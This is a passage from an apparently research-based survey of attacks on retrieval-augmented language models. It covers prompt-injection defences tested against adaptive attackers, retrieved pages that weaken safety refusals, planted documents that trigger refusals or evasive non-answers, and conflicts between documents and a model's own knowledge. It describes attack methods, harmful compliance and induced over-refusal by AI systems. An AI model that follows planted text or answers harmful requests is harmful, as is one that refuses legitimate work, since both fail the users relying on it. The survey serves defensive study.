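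The scatter term helped reduce ASR. With Llama 3.1 70B, keeping the five spans most similar to the question gave an ASR of 7.6%, compared with 0.6% for MINE. MINE barely affected accuracy on text without injections (92.2% with it, 92.5% without).

The table shows results for that model on the 694 short passages. The fixed-attack results are averages over five styles. For the adaptive attack, the researchers used full knowledge of MINE to plant two commands that matched the document's topic, one near each end.

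| Defence | Accuracy, fixed attacks | ASR, fixed attacks | Accuracy, adaptive attack | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 70.5% | 13.7% | 90.2% |
| Sandwich prompting | 68.2% | 29.4% | 80.0% | 16.3% |
| INDIRECT-PIA | 69.0% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| MELON | 30.2% | 14.2% | 9.8% | 16.6% |
| MINE | 91.9% | 0.6% | 85.5% | 4.8% |

MELON, a defence for tool-using assistants, runs the model a second time with the user's task hidden. If the model behaves the same way, the behaviour must come from the documents, so MELON treats it as an injection.

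Phan and colleagues call MINE the only usable defence against the adaptive attack. That seems too strong, because sandwich prompting still gave 80% correct answers and did better here than against the fixed attacks. The attack was adapted only to MINE, so the last two columns don't show how well the other defences would work against an attacker who had studied them. MINE did worse on long documents, where the adaptive attack succeeded 23.2% of the time and accuracy fell to 65.1%.

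Because MINE filters by relevance, it has no basis for dropping a false claim about holiday, which is as relevant to the holiday question as the true rule. The method also assumes ordinary prose, and Phan and colleagues warn that tables and code may produce spans too coarse to isolate a command. Filtering would presumably help less when a user asks for a summary of a whole document, since almost any part could be relevant.

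### Attackers who adapt, and what developers report

Most defences do much worse once an attacker can adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), human attackers and automated methods broke 12 well-known defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, some completely and the rest substantially. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study in which adaptive attacks beat each of eight indirect-injection defences more than half the time.

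*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before delivery, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This defence suits secrets because the operator knows in advance what must not appear, but no such check exists for an error such as a wrong holiday allowance.

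AI developers publish their own measurements in system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful attacks. The August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 card gives an ASR of about 0.05% for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and an average of 3.77% for instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and other tool outputs, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The second figure is more relevant to RAG because direct attacks come from the users themselves.

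The success rate per attempt also understates the risk from a persistent attacker. In one setting covered by Anthropic's system card of February 2026, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards, VentureBeat reports. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some test scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

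Newer models resist injection better. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the model as the company's most robust so far on the external benchmark for indirect injection. Both companies have released newer models since. These tests mostly concern assistants that act through tools, and they differ too much between companies to rank the models.

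### Why remembered facts offer little protection

A model that has learned the capital of Australia can check that answer against a document that names the wrong city. Factual knowledge offers no such check on an instruction like "send this file", because an instruction is neither true nor false. Google warns about attacks in which emails, documents and calendar invitations tell an assistant to send out a user's data. Rai cites an experiment in which one poisoned email made a leading model send out SSH keys, the credentials for logging in to other computers.

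A model's training knowledge can help it resist an injected command that dictates the answer to a factual question. If a retrieved document contains a command to name Sydney as Australia's capital, the assistant could ignore the document and answer Canberra. However, Zhurekbay and colleagues found that injected commands were highly successful even against GPT-5.2.

SecAlign and the instruction hierarchy also change the model's parameters, but they train the model in whose instructions to follow. A model that learned this perfectly could still give a wrong answer based on a false page about leave. Similarly, a model with extensive factual knowledge could still send the file if a retrieved document contained an instruction to do so. The operator can also limit the damage without changing the model, by not letting an assistant that only answers questions about the handbook send files or open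 outside addresses.

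## Retrieved text that weakens or over-triggers safety training

Adding retrieved documents to a prompt can also lead a model to answer a harmful question it would otherwise have refused, or to refuse a harmless one. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but mostly on prompts that contain only the request.

### Jailbreaks without a command

A jailbreak through retrieval differs from an indirect prompt injection in that the user may want the harmful answer, and the document need not contain a command. The maintenance manual for the workshop press was one example. An attacker could plant harmful material, but most of the evidence concerns ordinary pages that nobody has tampered with. A detector that looks for injected instructions would find nothing in them.

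### Eleven models with and without retrieval

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered each question once on its own and once with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, judged the responses.

Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe responses with retrieval. Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories in which it gave unsafe responses rose from 7 to all 16. Telling the models to use their own knowledge as well as the documents made almost no difference.

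Unsafe documents could explain some of the unsafe responses, since Wikipedia describes famous malware, for example, but only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a paragraph that two language-model judges both considered unsafe. The table shows the share of unsafe responses in each case.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
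| Llama 2 70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |

Unsafe documents were the most likely to lead to unsafe responses, but they were rare, so about 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe responses came from document sets labelled safe. Some of those labels may be wrong, because a paragraph was labelled unsafe only if both judges flagged it. An and colleagues checked a sample by hand and were satisfied with the method.

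They then read some of the unsafe responses that followed safe documents. In some, the model had put harmless information to harmful use, for example by turning a page about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it had added harmful details from its parametric knowledge, even though the prompt told it to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that safety training never covered summarising sources, so a model that starts on that task no longer treats the topic as dangerous.

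Models that were safer without retrieval were mostly safer with it too. Gemma 7B looked like an exception only because it was bad at using documents. On 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the supplied paragraphs, it refused 22.2% and answered 42.5% correctly. Every other model refused less than 5% and answered at least 63% correctly.

A single paragraph was enough to change a model's behaviour, and more paragraphs made it worse. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that one document was also enough in systems that run their own searches. Raising retrieval accuracy from 16.8% to 49.7% did not restore safety.

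An and colleagues also tried two automated methods of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Both use the model's parameters to find a string of text that makes the model comply when added to a harmful question. Strings that worked on Llama 3 8B without retrieval mostly failed once the prompt contained documents. Searching for strings with the documents in place worked better, but adding the finished string to the search query changed which documents the retriever returned. This does not make RAG safer overall, because the models answered more plain harmful questions with retrieval than without it. A developer who tested a RAG system only with strings found on the model without retrieval would underestimate the risk.

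### Separating the topic from the answer

An and colleagues let a retriever choose the documents, so they could not control how much of the harmful answer each set contained. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) supplied the documents themselves. They used 346 harmful questions, each answered in a particular Wikipedia article. They put every question to five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters under four conditions: no documents, a set that included the answer, documents on the same topic that lacked it, and random harmless documents. The table shows how often the models gave the correct, and so potentially dangerous, answer.

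| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three automated judges voted separately on whether each response was harmful. Their rates were lower than these, partly because they passed some answers with an "educational purposes" caveat. Every model gave harmful responses most often when the documents included the answer. When the documents were on topic but did not include the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful responses about as often as they did without retrieval, or less often. Phi-4's rate was slightly higher than without retrieval but still very low, and only Qwen's clearly rose. Random documents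 produced the fewest harmful responses, so a longer prompt alone does not weaken safety training.

The 2025 finding therefore partly holds. Retrieval made all five models less safe when the answer was in the documents, even though the source was Wikipedia. Safe documents made a clear difference to only one model. Phi-4 and Llama fit the rule that the safest model without retrieval is also the safest with retrieval, but Qwen went from third safest to least safe.

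The benchmark may understate the effect of on-topic documents. Many of its questions depend on details from a single article, which a small model may never have memorised, whereas An and colleagues took their questions from general collections of harmful requests. Each result comes from a single run, and the judges agreed only moderately, so small differences such as Phi-4's are weak evidence.

Some of the apparent safety is also fragile. Without documents, Phi-4 refused one dangerous question as inappropriate and unsafe. Given random pages about gardening, it declined the same question because the documents did not mention the subject. A model that declines only for lack of information may well answer once someone uploads a page that contains it.

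### When a warning makes things worse

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested whether the side a page takes affects how safely a model responds. They collected 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests and had eight open models fetch a page before answering. A language model scored each response from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

The average score was 1.80 without retrieval, 1.72 with irrelevant pages, and 2.91 with pages that would help someone carry out the request. Pages that argued or warned against the request also raised the average, to 2.25. They raised the score for seven of the eight models, and reliably for five. In one case, a page about evacuating a building led Qwen 2.5 14B to write a bomb threat that it had refused to write without the page.

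RAG-Safety-Bench also includes three of these models, and the two studies agree about them. Warning pages raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 1.97 to 2.90, but barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's and did not raise Gemma 3 12B's. The disagreement over whether safe documents are dangerous seems to come largely from the choice of models.

The effect was also small for some commercial models. Warning pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1, but raised those of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61. All of these models are now old. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

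Nawal and colleagues found that the harmful details in these responses were often not on the warning page, so they probably came from the model's training. Hiding the page's topical keywords restored refusals, so the page seems to trigger the harmful responses by introducing the subject.

Relying on its own memory would therefore help a model only when the document supplies the harmful answer. If the document supplies only the topic, the model could still answer from the dangerous knowledge it already has. It would need to refuse as it does without documents, which is a different skill from preferring its own facts.

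Models can also give harmful answers without retrieving anything. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), Mistral 7B fetched a page for 7.8% of harmful requests. It answered the rest from memory, and 64.5% of those answers were harmful.

### Filters and training for harmful requests

Screening passages works poorly here because the passages are often harmless. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, the classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged 18.8% of the warning pages and only 39.4% of those that directly enabled harm. When it saw the harmful request together with the page, it flagged 86.1% of the pairs and none of 488 harmless pairs. But when the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral request to summarise the page, it flagged only 35.0%, so it was mainly reacting to the request.

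Checking the model's response is a better fit, because it doesn't matter whether the harmful detail came from the document or from memory. With Llama Guard 3 as an output filter, 5.1% of responses were still harmful with retrieval, compared with 3.6% without retrieval. But the filter also wrongly flagged 21 to 25% of acceptable responses.

An and colleagues recommend safety training designed for RAG. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) developed such training for models that write their own search queries. They mixed ordinary questions with harmful requests and let the model search during training. They rewarded correct answers to the ordinary questions and safe, helpful responses to the harmful requests, and gave a smaller reward or penalty for each search query. This cut a 7-billion-parameter model's harmful output by more than 90% across three test sets. The model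 answered ordinary questions about as accurately as one trained for accuracy alone.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in plain conversation carries over only partly to retrieval. *Before Retrieval Begins* reports that this training made some models fetch pages for harmful requests less often, but did not stop them from doing so.

### Refusing harmless questions

Retrieved text can also accidentally make a model refuse harmless questions. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, paired harmless questions with passages, some of them harmful. For example, a question about assessing chest pain might come with a passage about a forged medical certificate. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions in the test set, while Qwen 1.5 7B refused 4.7%. In tests on Llama 3 8B, refusals rose with the number of harmful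 passages.

Maskey and colleagues reduced these refusals without retraining. They averaged the model's internal states separately for harmless questions it answered and harmless questions it wrongly refused, then added the difference to its internal states as it wrote its response. Refusals fell to 4.3% for Llama and to zero for Qwen. But the main results cover only harmless questions, and making a model less inclined to refuse could also make it answer harmful ones.

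An attacker can cause refusals on purpose. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one document per harmless question that made answering it look dangerous or unlawful. The document contained no command, but the model refused because it applied the criteria it had learned in safety training to a false account of the situation.

Without a filter, the attack blocked between 46% and 94.5% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. More capable models were not safer. GPT-5.2 had the highest share of questions blocked among the nine models on HotpotQA. An earlier attack that planted explicit orders to refuse blocked 82 to 99% of HotpotQA questions, but at most 7% once an injection filter screened new documents. Li and colleagues' documents still blocked 50 to 76% with the same filter, because they contained no explicit orders for it to detect.

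The attacker didn't need access to the target model either. Documents that Li and colleagues had refined only against Llama 3 8B blocked 83.3% of Natural Questions queries on GPT-5.2. They attribute this to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that developers train different models to recognise similar categories of risk and refuse on similar grounds. A document that triggers a refusal in one model is therefore likely to trigger one in another.

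The transfer is clear, but the explanation is less certain because Li and colleagues counted a success whenever the model refused or said it was unable to answer. Some models may have treated the question as dangerous, while others may have treated the documents as inconclusive. Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish these cases as unwillingness and lack of information.

None of the defences tested on GPT-5.2 worked consistently. Rewording the user's question lowered the attack's success rate on MS MARCO from 68.5% to 43.8%, but hardly changed it on the other two datasets. A fake-news classifier lowered it from 76.3% to 53.7% on Natural Questions but had almost no effect on MS MARCO. Checking each refusal a second time barely helped, because the planted document supplied a plausible safety reason for refusing. Filters sometimes made the attack more effective by removing genuine passages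 and leaving the planted one.

### Fluent answers that settle nothing

In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call soft failure, in which the model responds fluently and on topic but never commits to an answer. This is harder for an operator to notice than a refusal, which can at least be counted. For example, an employee who asked about carrying over holiday would get a paragraph about how leave policies vary, and would probably think the handbook was unclear.

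Developers train models to hedge when evidence is uncertain, so a document that invents disagreement or ambiguity can make a model hedge about a settled fact. With one planted document per question, Zhang and colleagues produced soft failures on 80 to 98% of questions across three datasets and three older models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B). Outright refusals stayed below 15%. The researchers used the same usefulness score to choose the documents and to measure the attack's success, which could inflate the results, but they also checked the scores against human ratings and other judge models.

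Standard monitoring missed these answers. Safety classifiers recorded almost no refusals, and a filter for unnatural text did little better than chance on Natural Questions. Retrieving ten passages instead of four did not help. Checking whether the response answers the question would be more direct, but it would also flag honest answers about gaps in the corpus and could not recover the missing fact.

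Answering from memory looks more promising here than for harmful requests, because many of the test questions concern public facts. A model that has learned the answer could give it despite the planted document. However, training a model to keep its answer when a document contradicts it may not be enough, because a document can induce a refusal without proposing a different answer. The model has no memorized answer for the carry-over rule, so it would have to rely on the genuine handbook page over the planted one.

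## Conflicts between retrieved text and the model's own knowledge

A knowledge conflict occurs when retrieved text disagrees with the model's parametric knowledge. Retrieved passages can also disagree with one another, but an assistant that finds only one relevant page, as the handbook assistant usually does, can compare that page only with its own knowledge.

### Four cases and three examples

For a question with one right answer, the model's knowledge and the retrieved text can each be right or wrong.

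| | Retrieved text is right | Retrieved text is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's knowledge is right** | The two agree, and either will do | The model should keep its own answer |
| **Model's knowledge is wrong** | The model should follow the text | Neither source has the answer, so the model should say it does not know |

The retrieved text and the model may both make the same error, as when a web page repeats a common misconception, so no conflict is visible. The table also leaves out questions whose answers the model never learned, such as the one about the employer's carry-over rule.

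A model trained before the 2026 men's football World Cup final learned that Argentina held the title. If a user asks who holds it now, and a news report from after the final says that Spain beat Argentina, the model should follow the report. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives this example of a fact that changed, and adds that models should also withstand false information planted in a prompt.

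The model may have learned that employers commonly allow ten days of carry-over, while this employer's handbook allows five. Both can be true, because the first is about employers in general. The model should follow the handbook, and retraining it on newer public data would not remove the conflict.

If a planted page names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model should keep its own answer, Canberra. But a page claiming that Australia moved its capital to Sydney last month would look much like the report of the football final.

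Models are not good at labelling why sources conflict. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) tested systems on this task. Their F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 27.5 to 72.7 out of 100 for outdated information. No system scored above 25 for misinformation, though the test had only four misinformation cases, too few to measure the ability properly.

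A large disagreement is a sign of conflict, but its size also does not show whether to trust the retrieved text or the model. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the same questions with right and wrong contexts and measured how much each context changed the model's prediction of the first word of its answer. Wrong contexts changed the prediction somewhat more on average, but the average change they caused was almost the same when the model knew the right answer (0.375) as when it did not (0.367).

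### Should the model follow its documents?

Some researchers argue that a RAG model should follow its documents. The main reasons for using RAG are that the operator can update the answers and the user can check them, and both benefits are lost when the model falls back on its own knowledge.

The model may also answer when it should decline because the knowledge base lacks the answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial systems on such questions. Google's Gemini answered in 53 of 54 trials, while OpenAI's system answered 12 times and CustomGPT.ai's 9 times. If an employee handbook did not cover a question, an assistant that answered anyway could present a typical employer's rule as the company's own.

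Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, trained models to follow documents more closely. They first built a test, ConFiQA, by changing one or more facts in accurate descriptions of well-known people and places. They called an answer "faithful" if it followed the altered passage and "stubborn" if it gave the real-world fact. On the simplest questions, Llama 2 7B gave the passage's answer 61.5% of the time and GPT-4o 12.1%. Newer and larger models tended to be more stubborn.

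Their training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It minimises this loss:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P(y_f \mid x)}{P_0(y_f \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P(y_s \mid x)}{P_0(y_s \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

*x* is the passage and question, and $y_f$ and $y_s$ are the faithful and stubborn answers. *P* is an answer's probability under the model being trained, and $P_0$ is its probability under the original model. σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the model may drift from the original. The loss falls as the faithful answer gains probability and the stubborn one loses it. Swapping $y_f$ and $y_s$ would train the model to favor the stubborn answer.

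After this training, Qwen2 7B gave the passage's answer to 74.3% of the simplest questions, up from 24.0%. Across the three parts of ConFiQA, the average gains for four models ranged from 35% to 280% of their original scores. Their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy without documents, changed by at most about two points. Bi and colleagues recommend making such training standard.

The TruthfulQA result shows that the models kept their knowledge, but not that they would use it to reject a false document. In ConFiQA, every faithful answer is false in the real world. A model that learns to prefer such answers is learning to do what an attacker wants when planting a poisoned page, and Bi and colleagues did not test such a model against poisoned pages. They also acknowledge that they had not validated the method extensively in ordinary RAG use.

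Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) take a milder position in *SPARK*. They also train for faithfulness to retrieved text, but grant that parametric knowledge can help when the evidence is insufficient or unreliable. Their method can strengthen or weaken the influence of parametric knowledge.

The opposing view is that the model should give the true answer even when its documents contradict it. In May 2024 a search engine advised its users to put glue in pizza sauce and eat one rock a day. Pham Van and Tran point out that both answers were faithful to retrieved pages, a forum joke and a satirical article. Users asking for advice don't want answers faithful to such pages, although someone asking for a summary of the satirical article does.

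Pham Van and Tran show why no fixed rule can suit every system. Let *f* be the share of retrieved contexts that are right. A rule that ignores *f* has an average score of

$$S(f) = f\,S_{\text{right}} + (1-f)\,S_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $S_{\text{right}}$ and $S_{\text{wrong}}$ are its scores on right and wrong contexts. This is a straight line, so a rule that does well at one end and badly at the other suits only some values of *f*.

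GRACE, a set of questions built to test this, includes both right and altered contexts. Each method's score is its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. With a Qwen model, methods that follow the context or leave the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 on right contexts and −57 to −74 on wrong ones. Astute RAG, which starts from the model's own knowledge, scored 40 and −8. At the midpoints of the first two ranges, following the context would beat Astute RAG only if more than about two thirds of contexts were right.

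A well-kept handbook is comfortably above that level. But *f* is an average over all questions, and an attacker chooses which questions to target. A few planted pages could make every context for the holiday question wrong while barely changing *f*, so an operator who set the rule by the average would leave that question unprotected.

### How often the document wins

Current models usually follow a single document that contradicts their own knowledge. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Without the sentence, the models had answered only 46 to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases the sentence did not override a fact the model knew. But on the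 third of questions about the best-known subjects, the models still gave the false answer 97 to 99% of the time.

The models were less likely to give the document's false answer if they had already answered the question. When the conversation included GPT-5.5's earlier answer, the model switched to the false one 84.0% of the time, and 71.0% of the time for the best-known subjects. Prompting the models to use their own knowledge instead of the document had a much larger effect. In a test of 100 questions with this prompt, the three commercial models gave the false answer 6 to 12% of the time, compared with 51% for Llama 4 Maverick and 71% for DeepSeek V3.

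Earlier studies disagreed about whether models keep their learned answers or follow false text, and Jeripity Venkata attributes much of this to how coherent the false text was. In a 2021 study, researchers swapped a name in an otherwise unchanged passage, and models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time. In a later study, models gave the false answer about 96% of the time when shown fluent passages written to support it. Fouilhé and colleagues found the same pattern in all 31 open models they tested, where expanding a one-sentence contradiction into a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made the false answer more likely. This may also explain why GPT-4o so often kept its learned answer on ConFiQA, which swaps names in accurate descriptions. Attackers can write fluent text, so the rates measured with fluent passages are the better guide to poisoning.

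Fouilhé and colleagues also found that larger models relied more on what they had learned in training, but that rewording the question could change a model's reliance by up to 95 percentage points. A figure for how often a model follows its documents is therefore of little use without the prompt.

*In RAG We Trust?* shows how much the prompt can matter. It measured the effect of an attacker altering up to three retrieved passages by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting negations. The system used Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and always received three passages. The losses in the table are shares of the answers that were correct before the alterations, while the other two columns cover all answers.

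| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Answers that declined to commit | Answers repeating an altered detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 34.8% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 46.0% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 62.9% | 15.2% |

Most of the lost answers did not become the attacker's answer. Instead, the model increasingly declined to commit to an answer. A refusal does not show that the model rejected the false text, because it also declined to commit in more than half of the answers that repeated an altered detail. The test had only 37 distinct questions, so the true loss with three altered passages could plausibly be from 52 to 92%.

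The system prompt allowed the model to answer only from the supplied passages. When given three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages and a prompt to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% correctly, compared with 77.6% when given clean retrieved passages. The correct answers it lost with clean passages were to questions for which the retriever had missed the relevant text. For example, when asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model named the San Francisco 49ers without passages but reported insufficient information with them.

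The model therefore had the knowledge to resist many of the altered passages, but the operator's instruction did not allow it to use that knowledge. The 72.0% reflects how closely the model followed that instruction as much as how easily false text misled it. Removing the instruction might recover many of the lost answers, but these questions were about famous people and places. For the handbook assistant, the same instruction keeps the model from inventing a carry-over rule.

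Prompting a model to be sceptical of retrieved text does not always stop it from repeating false claims. In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) told models to treat the context as possibly misleading and to put factual accuracy first. One of their datasets was NQ-Swap, a version of Natural Questions in which the passage contains a substituted wrong answer. Qwen2.5 14B answered 91.5% of these questions correctly without documents and 42.0% with the misleading passages. Across five models and three such datasets, an average of 57.9% of answers repeated the misleading claim and 25.8% were correct. Because the prompt alone worked so poorly, Jin and colleagues developed Intent-Guided Decoding, which adjusts the model's word choices as it writes.

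The same experiments show that the model would lose accuracy by ignoring documents. On SQuAD, whose questions are about particular paragraphs, Qwen2.5 14B scored 31.2% without documents and 94.2% with genuine ones, under the same sceptical prompt.

Newer models can fail in this way too. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the accompanying passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. GPT-5.5 did far better with a similar prompt in Jeripity Venkata's test, but that test used a single sentence with a randomly chosen wrong name rather than a plausible passage. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to use only the passage, it still drew on its own knowledge, which lowered its accuracy by about 31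 points when the contradiction was implausible.

According to *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), when the retrieved text was noisy, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered scientific questions mostly from what they had learned in training. GPT-5.5 was good at finding the relevant documents, but the details of its answers typically did not come from them. A reader could therefore see an appropriate source beside an answer that the model had not taken from it. Noisy text that does not answer the question is much easier for a model to ignore than a planted page that answers it clearly.

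### Differences between models and kinds of error

A model that knows the right answer may still abandon it. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested five models on 700 multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. For each question, a language model wrote a reference document containing the answer, then corrupted it in four ways. The prompt gave no instruction to trust or distrust the five retrieved documents. The table shows accuracy for each kind of corruption, averaged over three levels of severity.

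| Model | No documents | Clean | Wrong answer substituted | Contradiction | Number errors | Filler text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 51.0% | 92.2% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 89.2% | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 65.0% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% | 42.1% | 92.5% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 31.7% | 88.6% | 94.0% |

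The models perform almost identically with clean documents, so an operator who tested only on a clean corpus would learn nothing about their resistance. When wrong answers were substituted in the documents, Opus 4.6 stayed close to its score without documents, while Qwen3 32B, which had scored higher than Opus 4.6 without documents, lost nearly two thirds of its accuracy. Closed-book accuracy sets a rough limit on what a model can recover from its own knowledge, but it doesn't determine how much of that knowledge the model uses.

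Claude 3 Haiku wrote all the corrupted documents, which may have biased the comparison between models by making the documents easier for other Claude models to recognise, though Sonnet 4 did much worse than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 scored higher with contradictory documents than with none, so those documents probably still contained clues to the right answer.

The last column does not support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that models discard off-topic text more easily than fluent misinformation. If Llama 3.1 8B had discarded the off-topic text, it would have scored about 42%, as it did without documents. It scored 94.0%, so most of the supposedly uninformative documents must have revealed the answer. The number errors also left the correct option marked. The experiment is good evidence about false answers, but not about irrelevant text.

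Its results also depend on all the retrieved documents having the same fault. When the retriever could choose among clean and corrupted versions, about 79% of the retrieved text was corrupted, yet Opus 4.6 scored 95.0% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.7%, partly because half of the kinds of corruption left the answer in place.

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found a smaller difference between models. When all the retrieved text was wrong, GPT-4o abandoned correct knowledge in 56.8% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 56.3%. Both tended to express more confidence in their wrong answers as the share of misleading text grew.

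### What happens inside the model

Language models are built mainly from attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Experiments on factual recall suggest that the feed-forward layers supply much of the recalled information about a person or place when the name appears.

A contradicting document seems to interfere with this recall. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) studied models that accept both text and images. When they blocked attention from the name of a person, building or artwork to the contradicting passage, the models shifted strongly towards their learned answers. Most of that shift disappeared when they restored the feed-forward outputs from an ordinary run. The attention heads therefore appear to act early, suppressing recall before the learned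 answer can compete with the one in the document.

Gemma 3 12B was asked which country a building was in, with a false statement in the prompt. It gave the learned answer 2% of the time when the question named the building and 83% of the time when the question showed a photograph. The researchers' explanation is that the model takes longer to identify a building from a photograph, so it suppresses the learned answer too late. The difference was much smaller or absent for some other models and questions.

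The older paper *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) traced the model's own knowledge and the retrieved text to separate components, "memory heads" and "context heads", in GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019. Removing heads of one type made the model favour the other source. The paper also found that when the prompt contained both a true and a false passage, the model chose the answer it had learned 97.6% of the time, by copying it from the true passage. One genuine page may therefore help a model keep its own answer, at least if the model is as old as GPT-2 XL.

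The same attention head can favour either the retrieved document or the model's own knowledge, depending on the information that reaches it from earlier layers. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) removed heads from Gemma 2B one at a time while it answered questions about capital cities. Removing one head made the document's answer 13 percentage points more likely when the conflicting text was a single false sentence, but 17 points less likely when it was a coherent passage. Two of the four most influential heads showed this reversal.

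Removing many helpful heads together can therefore be worse than removing a few. With a coherent false passage, the probability of the learned answer was 0.03 in the original model, 0.12 with the best single head removed, 0.24 with the best three removed and 0.14 with the best ten removed. The drop at ten probably occurred because changes in earlier layers altered what the later heads did. The paper's own method, JuICE, selects only heads that help across several types of conflict. It runs the model twice, recording those heads' outputs on the first run and adding scaled copies on the second.

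*SPARK* works on the feed-forward layers instead. For each layer it adjusts one multiplier, α, as the model writes:

$$h_{\text{next}} = h + \alpha\,\text{FFN}(h)$$

Here *h* is the model's internal state at that point, and FFN is what the layer adds to it (the formula omits a rescaling step). An α below 1 weakens the layer's contribution and an α above 1 strengthens it. Training sets α by rewarding answers that match the reference, so no one has to work out in advance where a fact is stored. The method scored up to 3.49% higher than competing methods on standard RAG tasks.

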